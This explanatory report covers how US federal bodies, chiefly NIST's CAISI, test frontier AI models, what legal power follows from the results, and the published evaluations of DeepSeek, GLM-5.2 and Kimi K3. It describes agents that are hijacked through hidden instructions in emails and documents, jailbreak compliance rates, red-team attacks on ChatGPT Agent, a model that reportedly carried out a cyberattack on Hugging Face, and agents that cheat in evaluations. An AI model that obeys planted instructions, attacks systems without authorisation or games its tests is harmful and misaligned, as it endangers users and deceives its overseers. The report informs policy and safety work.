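# From AI Model Evaluation to Regulatory Action in the US Federal Government

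## Why testing, standard-setting and enforcement sit in different federal bodies

The United States has no federal regulator for artificial intelligence. Lawyers from Cravath, Swaine & Moore, answering questions in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), also found "no single, comprehensive federal law" on the use, development or deployment of AI. Several federal bodies deal with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. One office tests them. Others write technical guidance about them, buy them, control their export, or bring cases against companies that deceive customers about them. An evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, has no legal effect by itself. A worrying result leads to action only if another body takes it up, using a power that Congress granted for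 other purposes.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does most of the civilian testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department with no general regulatory power. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* points out that CAISI cannot issue regulations either. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that neither federal officials nor the frontier companies have any legal duty to heed CAISI's findings.

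### Four steps from a test to a consequence

People who ask whether the government "tests AI for safety" often have four separate activities in mind. Suppose a developer has finished a model and someone wants to know whether it can break into computer networks. The first activity is measurement. Testers give the model a hundred hacking tasks, and it completes sixty. Second, somebody must judge that result against a threshold, for instance that a model completing more than half the tasks should not be released to the public without extra safeguards. This judgement is partly technical and partly a matter of policy, since the same skill helps people who defend networks. Third, an official with the legal power to do so orders the developer to hold the model back or change it. Fourth, if the developer refuses, someone has to enforce the order with a fine, a court injunction or a prosecution.

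CAISI tests frontier models. Security agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) are responsible for setting a classified threshold under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, though a model that crosses it enters only a voluntary review. The power to issue binding orders belongs to bodies such as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct. Courts and the Justice Department handle much of the enforcement. CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security both answer to the Secretary of Commerce, but they work under different laws, and no statute requires the bureau to act on a CAISI result.

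Older fields of safety regulation combine these activities more closely. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, contrasts AI with cars, for which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. NHTSA can also order a recall, but it does not approve each car before sale; manufacturers certify their own compliance. For medicines, the manufacturer pays for the clinical trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the data and can refuse approval, so testing and enforcement are separate there too.

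The FDA and NHTSA have a legal link between a test result and an order. Congress has written no such link for frontier models. The missing link explains why AI evaluations lack force better than the mere separation of tester and regulator does. Giving the evaluations force would not necessarily require a licensing regime, which forbids an activity until a government body approves it.

### What allows an agency to bind a company

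A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. Congress has divided powers over companies in two main ways. Some powers are assigned by sector, with the FDA regulating medicines and medical devices, NHTSA regulating vehicles, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulating securities markets. Others are assigned by regulatory tool, so one agency controls exports in many industries, purchasing officials set the terms on which the government buys, and the FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. A general-purpose model fits the sector pattern badly. If a company builds one into a diagnostic tool, the FDA may have authority over the tool, but the underlying model, which also writes poetry and software, does not become a medical device as a result.

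An agency usually turns a statute into detailed duties through a regulation, which binds companies much as the statute does. An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch, and it can impose duties on a private company only where the Constitution or a statute gives the President the power to do so. The Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 because neither gave him that power. President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 illustrates these limits. It directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their "non-statutory documents", according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Companies may still use the old term, and it remains in the statutes, which only Congress can amend.

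The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues Binding Operational Directives, but they bind civilian federal agencies, not AI developers. Guidance is an agency's advice or its reading of the law. It indicates how the agency will probably use its powers, but a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. A contract binds whoever signs it, so the government can require tests from a supplier that it could not require as a regulator, as long as the firm wants the business.

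An agency that wants to write a regulation must also follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the important ones and explains its final choice. A company that objects can go to court, where judges may set the rule aside if the agency exceeded its statutory power, skipped the procedure or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way, which in practice often means that it failed to give adequate reasons. All this commonly takes a year or more, and a frontier developer can release several models in that time. The Act also affects how tests should be done, because an agency that bases a rule or an order on an evaluation needs a record that a judge can examine, and a secret or poorly documented test provides weak support.

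#### Old statutes and new technology

An agency that reads an existing statute broadly instead of waiting for Congress to pass a new one risks losing in court. In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes on the ground that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. This was an arguable reading of the statute, but in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) the Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that Congress had not meant to give the agency power over tobacco products as customarily sold. Congress gave the FDA that power in a new law in 2009.

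The Court has since made such attempts harder. Under the major questions doctrine, which it set out by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of an old phrase. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had since 1984 accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. They may find the agency's expertise persuasive, and they must still respect a statute that validly leaves a choice to the agency, but they can no longer defer to the agency just because the statute is ambiguous.

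If an agency decided that a frontier model was a "product" or a "device" under an act from the 1970s, it might forbid developers to release one without its approval. The developers would argue that Congress had nothing of the kind in mind when it passed the act, and that control over one of the country's largest industries is the sort of power Congress must grant in plain words. They would have a good chance of winning. An agency is much less likely to lose in court when it applies an old power in its ordinary way. The FTC, for example, can pursue a false claim about what a chatbot can do as it would any other false claim, without a new theory of AI.

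These doctrines constrain officials only if somebody sues. A company that sells to the government, or needs its goodwill, may comply with a legally doubtful demand and negotiate rather than sue. As a result, officials have more practical influence than their statutes suggest, and outsiders have fewer court rulings showing where the legal limits are.

### From Executive Order 14110 to the AI Action Plan

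President Biden made the most direct attempt to create a federal duty around model testing. In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, he directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and share the results of their safety tests. For most models the threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, chosen to cover the coming generation of systems. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for its authority over companies. Commerce proposed a regulation for regular reporting in September 2024 but had not completed it when the administration changed. Even if fully implemented, the scheme would have given officials information but no power to stop a release.

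The Biden administration also founded the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023 to develop tests and run them on models that companies shared by agreement. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This removed the legal basis for the reporting duty, but the institute survived. Because no statute had created the institute, the new administration could easily keep or remake it.

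On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The rhetoric changed more than the work. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign systems, and help industry write voluntary standards. It was also given the task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to put CAISI into statute, said the two versions of the office had "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

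In the autumn of 2026 the office changed its name again. NIST's page on the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists almost the same tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISI remains the better-known name. The three names in three years show how easily a department can change an office that exists by its own decision, whereas removing the legal duties of an agency with its own statute would take an act of Congress.

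In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, the administration's main statement of what it wanted evaluations to do (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Under the plan, CAISI would lead evaluations of frontier systems for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers. It would also look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, and examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. NIST, with CAISI, would publish guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations, both for their own missions and "for compliance with existing law". CAISI would also host meetings on evaluation at least twice a year for agencies and researchers.

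The White House addressed regulators in one sentence, which said that over time they should "explore the use of evaluations in their application of existing law to AI systems". Steptoe's lawyers saw this as a possible route to future rules if CAISI found a risk that an existing regime already covered. But the route is weak, because the sentence sets no deadline, names no regulator, and does not require any regulator to respond to CAISI's findings.

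The White House plan increased the government's capacity to measure AI models but made it less willing to tell companies what to do. The plan asked agencies to revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. It also called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden and of the FTC's final orders, so that the government could seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

Later policy has mostly kept to that pattern. The administration's legislative framework of 20 March 2026 included proposals for federal law to displace state law (preemption), but Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) treats these recommendations as a matter for Congress. In July, the Congressional Research Service described Executive Order 14409 as continuing an approach built on voluntary evaluations, partnerships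 with industry and agencies' existing powers. In October, Trump put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton in charge of coordinating federal AI policy, at the head of a new interagency group called the Super Intelligence Force, but this coordinating role does not expand what any agency may lawfully require of a company.

### The argument over dispersed authority

Critics of this arrangement think it leaves nobody answerable for a dangerous model. If one reached the public, CAISI could correctly reply that it only evaluates models, the export-control bureau that its concern is foreign access, and the FTC that nobody had deceived a customer. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare the reliance on laws written for other industries to the shortcuts that programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder.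 They want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

Ramzanali and Lenhart's best evidence comes from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart call this "presidential regulation", a term from the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rulemaking. In Transformer's account, CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but its findings had little influence on the order compared with the struggle among presidential advisers.

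Defenders of dispersed authority argue that AI should be regulated according to how people use it. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in September that "AI regulation should be use case and sector specific," according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump to Launch 'AI Force,' Name AI 'Czar'*. He pointed to drone delivery, self-driving vehicles and medical diagnostics, which already have different federal overseers. An error rate that is acceptable in film recommendations may be too high for cancer screening, and the FDA is better placed to judge that than a new AI agency would be. Obernolte sees CAISI as supporting this approach, with its evaluations providing a "regulatory toolbox" for the sector regulators.

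There is also a practical argument for separating testing from enforcement, which is that a company takes less of a risk when it shows an unreleased model to an office that cannot punish it. When security officials gained influence over evaluation in June 2026, analysts quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* thought developers might change their release plans for fear that officials would find a model risky and delay it. The weakness of relying on goodwill is that companies can stop providing access when they no longer want to cooperate.

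Some people object to a single AI agency because of who would control it. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator controlled by the White House. Events at CAISI give this argument some support. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials were informally reporting to a White House office. Critics feared that findings might be softened to please industry, while others hoped the move would bring the centre prominence and money. If a body this close to the White House could also block releases, a developer out of favour with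 the administration would have reason to worry.

The sector argument seems right for products but weak for the models themselves. A model's ability to write malware or help someone make a pathogen exists before anyone puts the model into a car or a clinic, and no sector regulator is responsible for it. Harm can also come before release. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI tools company. The argument from concentrated power is also weaker than it first appears. Authority was already dispersed in June, yet presidential advisers settled the matter among themselves, without a published standard that Anthropic or anyone else could have held them to. A statute with a stated threshold, a deadline and a right of appeal might restrain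 the White House more than the present gaps do, though much would depend on how independent Congress made the agency that applied it.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) offers a model between a single agency and the present arrangement. It is a private body that writes and enforces rules for broker-dealers under the SEC's supervision. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an equivalent for AI in the summer of 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July that the industry and the administration could soon converge on one. At the start of December, Ramzanali and Lenhart were still urging Congress to act.

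| Body | What it can test | What it can order | Over whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (in NIST) | Frontier models, by agreement | Nothing | Nobody |
| NSA, under Executive Order 14409 | Models' cyber capabilities, in classified tests | Nothing under that order | Nobody; developers volunteer |
| CISA | Security of federal civilian systems | Security directives | Civilian federal agencies |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | No regular model testing | Export restrictions and licences | Exporters, including AI developers |
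| FTC | No regular model testing; can demand records | An end to unfair or deceptive practices | Most businesses |
| FDA | Safety and effectiveness, mainly from makers' data | Refusal of approval; some recalls | Makers of medicines and medical devices |
| NHTSA | Vehicles, including crash tests | Safety standards; recalls | Makers of vehicles and vehicle equipment |
| SEC | Records of regulated firms | Disclosure; penalties | Securities issuers, brokers, advisers |
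| Purchasing agencies | Models on offer to them | Contract terms | Suppliers that sign |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing | Nothing; it coordinates policy | No private company |

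## How CAISI tests a model and what happens to the results

CAISI needs a developer's permission for only some of its tests. When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers the model acquires in training), anyone can download them, so CAISI can run these open-weight models on its own servers without permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private. CAISI can query the public versions as a customer would, but it needs the company's cooperation to test a model before release or with its protections switched off.

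### The agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024 with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. The institute would receive their major new models before and after public release and give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit the AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article counts these five companies as all the major American frontier developers, which leaves out Meta.

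In its announcement, NIST only outlined the terms of its agreements with developers. It set no minimum period of access before a release, mentioned no penalty for withdrawing, and did not say whether CAISI needs a developer's consent to publish a result. The companies seem to have considerable discretion. According to NIST, developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that sometimes they do not, and CAISI then has to test the version it gets. No law requires a developer to sign such an agreement, so presumably a developer can also let one lapse.

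Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* gives the fullest public account of one agreement. It explains that Microsoft and NIST will jointly develop datasets, workflows and methods for adversarial assessments, which probe a system for misuse and unexpected failures. Microsoft's involvement should improve the tests, since its engineers know where their systems tend to break. But Microsoft will also know what is in the datasets it helps build, so they cannot serve as surprise tests of its next model.

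### Access and testing

A commercial chatbot usually has two kinds of protection. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests, which CAISI calls model-level safeguards, and separate software filters the model's inputs and outputs, which CAISI calls system-level safeguards. CAISI wants the filters off when it tests what a model is capable of, because if a filter blocked half of the hacking tasks, the score would reflect the filter more than the model.

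CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the Chinese open-weight model with three American models (Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5) that ran without their system-level safeguards. The trained refusals stayed in place, so the results may understate what the models could do if someone removed those refusals. In one of the cyber tests, ExploitBench, a model gets a vulnerable version of the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Mythos Preview scored 57% of the available points and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

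CAISI tests a model's safeguards on the public version. It gave GLM-5.2 thirty plainly malicious hacking requests, first unaltered and then with the most effective of thirty publicly known jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve writing attack code without any stated malicious purpose. HijackEval tests a model working as an agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) in a simulated office. The office's emails, calendar entries and documents contain hidden instructions from an attacker, and CAISI records whether the model does the attacker's task instead of the user's.

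In biology, CAISI asks the model sensitive questions and grades how often it complies and how much relevant detail it provides, but not whether its answers are correct. This is reasonable for a test of safeguards, which should block such questions whether or not the model would answer them correctly, but it does not measure how much the model would help someone make a pathogen. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes no chemical test, although chemical weapons are part of CAISI's mandate. According to the trade publication CyberScoop, OpenAI has reported that government testers examined ChatGPT's "chemical-biological" capabilities.

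Some test questions are too sensitive to keep on an ordinary computer. A list of the hardest steps in making a nerve agent would be dangerous if it leaked, and much of what the government knows about such weapons is classified. The agreements therefore support testing in classified environments. Since CAISI's mandate is for unclassified evaluations, it probably depends on other agencies for facilities as well as expertise when the work is classified.

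CAISI brings those agencies in through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. The institute set up the taskforce in November 2024 with specialists from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. Evaluators from across the government may take part in a test, and they regularly give CAISI feedback through the taskforce. The taskforce is a group of experts and cannot order developers to do anything. The classified cyber benchmarking that the NSA leads under Executive Order 14409 is a separate process.

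### Two evaluations of DeepSeek

CAISI has twice published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. In September 2025 it compared three of them (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), including some that were public and others that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

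The gap in ability was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The security gap was much wider. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions, and in simulation the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. CAISI also found that one American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks.

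Commerce Secretary Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements support the narrower conclusion that a firm should not let an agent built on R1-0528 read strangers' emails without further protection. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. The AI Action Plan had asked for this kind of test, and the department that published the results also promotes American AI abroad. These are reasons to check how CAISI chose its tests and reference models, though they do not make the figures wrong.

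CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, carried out in April 2026 and published on 1 May, is easier to check in this respect. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Two of the nine benchmarks used tasks that developers were unlikely to have seen. One was PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language. The other was ARC-AGI-2, a restricted set of abstract puzzles.

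| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated) |
| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, restricted) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
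| Three mathematics contests | 96–100% | 92–95% | 90–93% | 96–97% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the overall score with a method based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. The method treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model i has an ability θᵢ and task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then scaled the abilities so that 400 points correspond to roughly ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 therefore means that its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93% of the time.

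CAISI's headline figure of an eight-month lag is based on DeepSeek V4's overall ability being close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The two sets of results differ mostly because of the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 is close behind Opus 4.6 or ahead of it on the public benchmarks, but trails it by about 16 points on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's training data may have contained public test questions or very similar material, or the model may be weaker at the long software tasks and unfamiliar puzzles that CAISI included, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

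#### How much depends on the method

The eight-month figure also depends on how CAISI weighted the results. It gave its five subject areas equal weight, but in this evaluation hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, so each of those benchmarks counted as much as the three mathematics contests combined. DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 in all three contests and roughly matched it in science, so its lag comes from hacking, software and abstract reasoning. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks. Another sensible choice of subjects would have given a different number of months, and a laboratory that wanted a model to answer chemistry questions would hardly notice the lag.

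Scores also depend on how a test is set up. CAISI limited each attempt at a hacking or PortBench task to a million weighted tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and a determined attacker could use more. It acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such settings. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when the testers left out a prompt that the developer had recommended. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in that assessment, but 24% in a joint British and American evaluation published two weeks after the full report's date of 8 July. These differences are too small to affect the main findings about Chinese and American models, but they could matter a great deal if a law attached a consequence to a particular score.

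For the cost comparison, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive. CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out what customers pay for failed attempts. In 2025, CAISI had found the American reference model cheaper, so the office did not simply repeat the message that its department had drawn from the earlier report.

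In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, makes the broader criticism that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. Most of CAISI's capability benchmarks do score the final result, though Kapoor was not talking about the DeepSeek reports in particular. HijackEval partly addresses his criticism by recording whether an agent carried out an attacker's task. CAISI has also published research on agents that cheat in evaluations, where a correct final answer may mean very little.

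NIST has since started another programme that could help with leaked test questions. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 27 July that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. A NIST notice of what appears to be the same programme describes a "sequestered testbed environment" for researchers, run by its Technology Test and Evaluation Division. Sequestered data stays with the tester, so a developer cannot train a model on it. NIST has long tested face-recognition software in a similar way, running companies' submitted algorithms on images the companies never see. The new platform could make scores more trustworthy, but a low score on it has no more legal effect than one from CAISI.

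### Where the results go

A developer usually hears about a problem privately. The best-documented case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product from July 2025 that operates a computer for the user. By OpenAI's account, CAISI's testers found two new security flaws in it. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the model, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. According to CyberScoop, the company has since expanded its partnership with CAISI to newer products.

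CAISI found flaws that OpenAI's own staff had missed, and customers were safer as a result. But OpenAI had strong reasons to fix them, because they threatened its own customers and the fix took a day. If CAISI instead found that a model was too good at attacking other people's networks, the remedy might be to delay a product on which the developer had spent heavily. NIST describes the purpose of its agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", but the ChatGPT Agent case is weak evidence that a developer would voluntarily accept such a delay.

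Other agencies learn of results by taking part in the tests or through the taskforce. This gives officials a better idea of what the models can do. An agency with its own powers might use the information, but it has no duty to. CAISI has also agreed to support evaluations for the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, but any binding requirement there comes from the purchase contract.

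The public sees only a small part of CAISI's work. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of unreleased models, and has since published at least two more, of GLM-5.2 and of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Since the 2025 reorganisation, its full reports on named models have concerned Chinese systems, with American models included for comparison. The Biden-era institute did publish joint American and British pre-deployment tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024. The current focus on Chinese models is understandable, because their developers have no agreement with CAISI that a critical report could put at risk. But it means that Americans who mostly use American models can learn less from the government's reports about those models than about Chinese ones.

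The Kimi K3 case also shows how little a published warning can do. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had tested the model on a simulated company network, where a full attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would have been harder to break into. Still, the results were evidence that a model anyone could soon download could sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network by itself. The testers could inform defenders, but CAISI had no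 authority to make Moonshot delay releasing the weights.

Even these public reports have since become less frequent or stopped. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun asking in August why the reports on AI systems had ceased. CAISI does seem to have stopped publishing model evaluations, of which the Kimi K3 assessment appears to be the latest, but by mid-November it had issued guidance on handling incidents during AI training and evaluation.

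### Money and leadership

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. If a technical specialist costs $250,000 a year including benefits and overheads, that would pay for forty people and leave nothing for computers. CAISI needs considerable computing power, and it ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 on rented high-end chips. The centre has also lost staff, and OpenAI and others want it to have more money and support. Companies that want their models tested competently have some reason to help fund a better-staffed office through their taxes, though they might also benefit from a small office that feels indebted to them.

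The office lacks a statute, which bills in Congress would give it, and its leadership has had little continuity. After the White House removed Collin Burns in April, Chris Fall took over and signed the May agreements. He resigned in July, leaving federal AI oversight without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Raman, who came from Purdue University's engineering faculty, was also new to government, as NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation on 6 July. In November he was still doing both jobs.

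Meanwhile, control was moving towards the White House. In October the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited the news site The Information. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, and a White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By late November Cairncross was also leaving. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* names Davies as his replacement. A developer that had negotiated its access with Fall in the spring would have dealt with several sets of superiors by the end of the year.

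### Should the tester also have the power to enforce?

One argument against giving CAISI powers is that a good test depends heavily on the developer's help. Testers need a version of the model without filters, advice on which settings produce its best performance, and ideally an honest account of the weaknesses the company knows about. A reluctant developer could hand over the model and nothing else. The testers would then probably get lower scores, as they did when they left out the recommended prompt for GLM-5.2, and in a test of dangerous capabilities a low score makes a model look safe. A company that expected a high score to delay its product would have a strong motive to cooperate poorly, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

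The software industry favours the voluntary arrangement. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called CAISI the right home for "convening AI companies and stakeholders on a voluntary basis", as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. His members would rather have a tester that can't punish them, but that preference doesn't refute the argument about candour.

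Critics reply that candour is of little use if nobody acts on the testers' findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that letting companies police their own models while leaving the government's role unclear weakens independent checks. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire outside evaluators. Developers can limit those outside evaluators' access or stop using them, as they can with CAISI.

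Companies seem willing to cooperate with a tester even when they have reason to fear it. NIST announced the May agreements one day after press reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. The companies must have been negotiating before then, so the reports alone cannot explain the agreements, but the prospect of stricter rules may have made a voluntary deal more attractive. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement during a bitter legal dispute with the Pentagon. Even a developer with good reason to distrust the government may want its testers' expertise or the credibility of having passed their tests.

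CAISI has no formal power, but its closeness to the White House gives companies a reason to withhold information, because presidential advisers may hear of a bad result and act on it informally. Yet the public has no assurance that anyone will act on a serious finding. A properly independent tester with no powers would encourage more candour, and a regulator with published rules would enforce safety better.

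American aviation separates the two functions without losing the findings. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which does not regulate them, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can demand evidence, but it cannot write safety rules. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must by law give a formal written reply within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal.

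Congress could give CAISI a similar position, with a legal right to see models and to receive a public answer, while another body kept the power to issue orders. Compulsory access would lose CAISI some goodwill and could not force engineers to be helpful, but it would at least stop a developer from refusing a test outright. Deciding who would have to reply is harder, because no federal official has a power over frontier models equivalent to that of the Secretary of Transportation, who oversees an agency that can ground an aircraft.

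## The pre-release review created by Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second way for the federal government to test frontier models before release. CAISI already tests for several kinds of danger under agreements with developers. Security agencies lead the new review, which covers only a model's cyber capabilities. Officials acted after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The administration wanted defenders to have such models before attackers did.

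Officials argued for weeks about how strict the programme should be. In May Trump abruptly decided not to sign a draft that, according to Gizmodo, would have let developers voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 90 days before its wider release. The final order cut the period to 30 days.

### Who decides what under section 3

In section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump ordered the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) to build a classified cyber benchmark and design a voluntary framework for developers within 60 days, by 1 August. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through NIST). The order does not mention CAISI.

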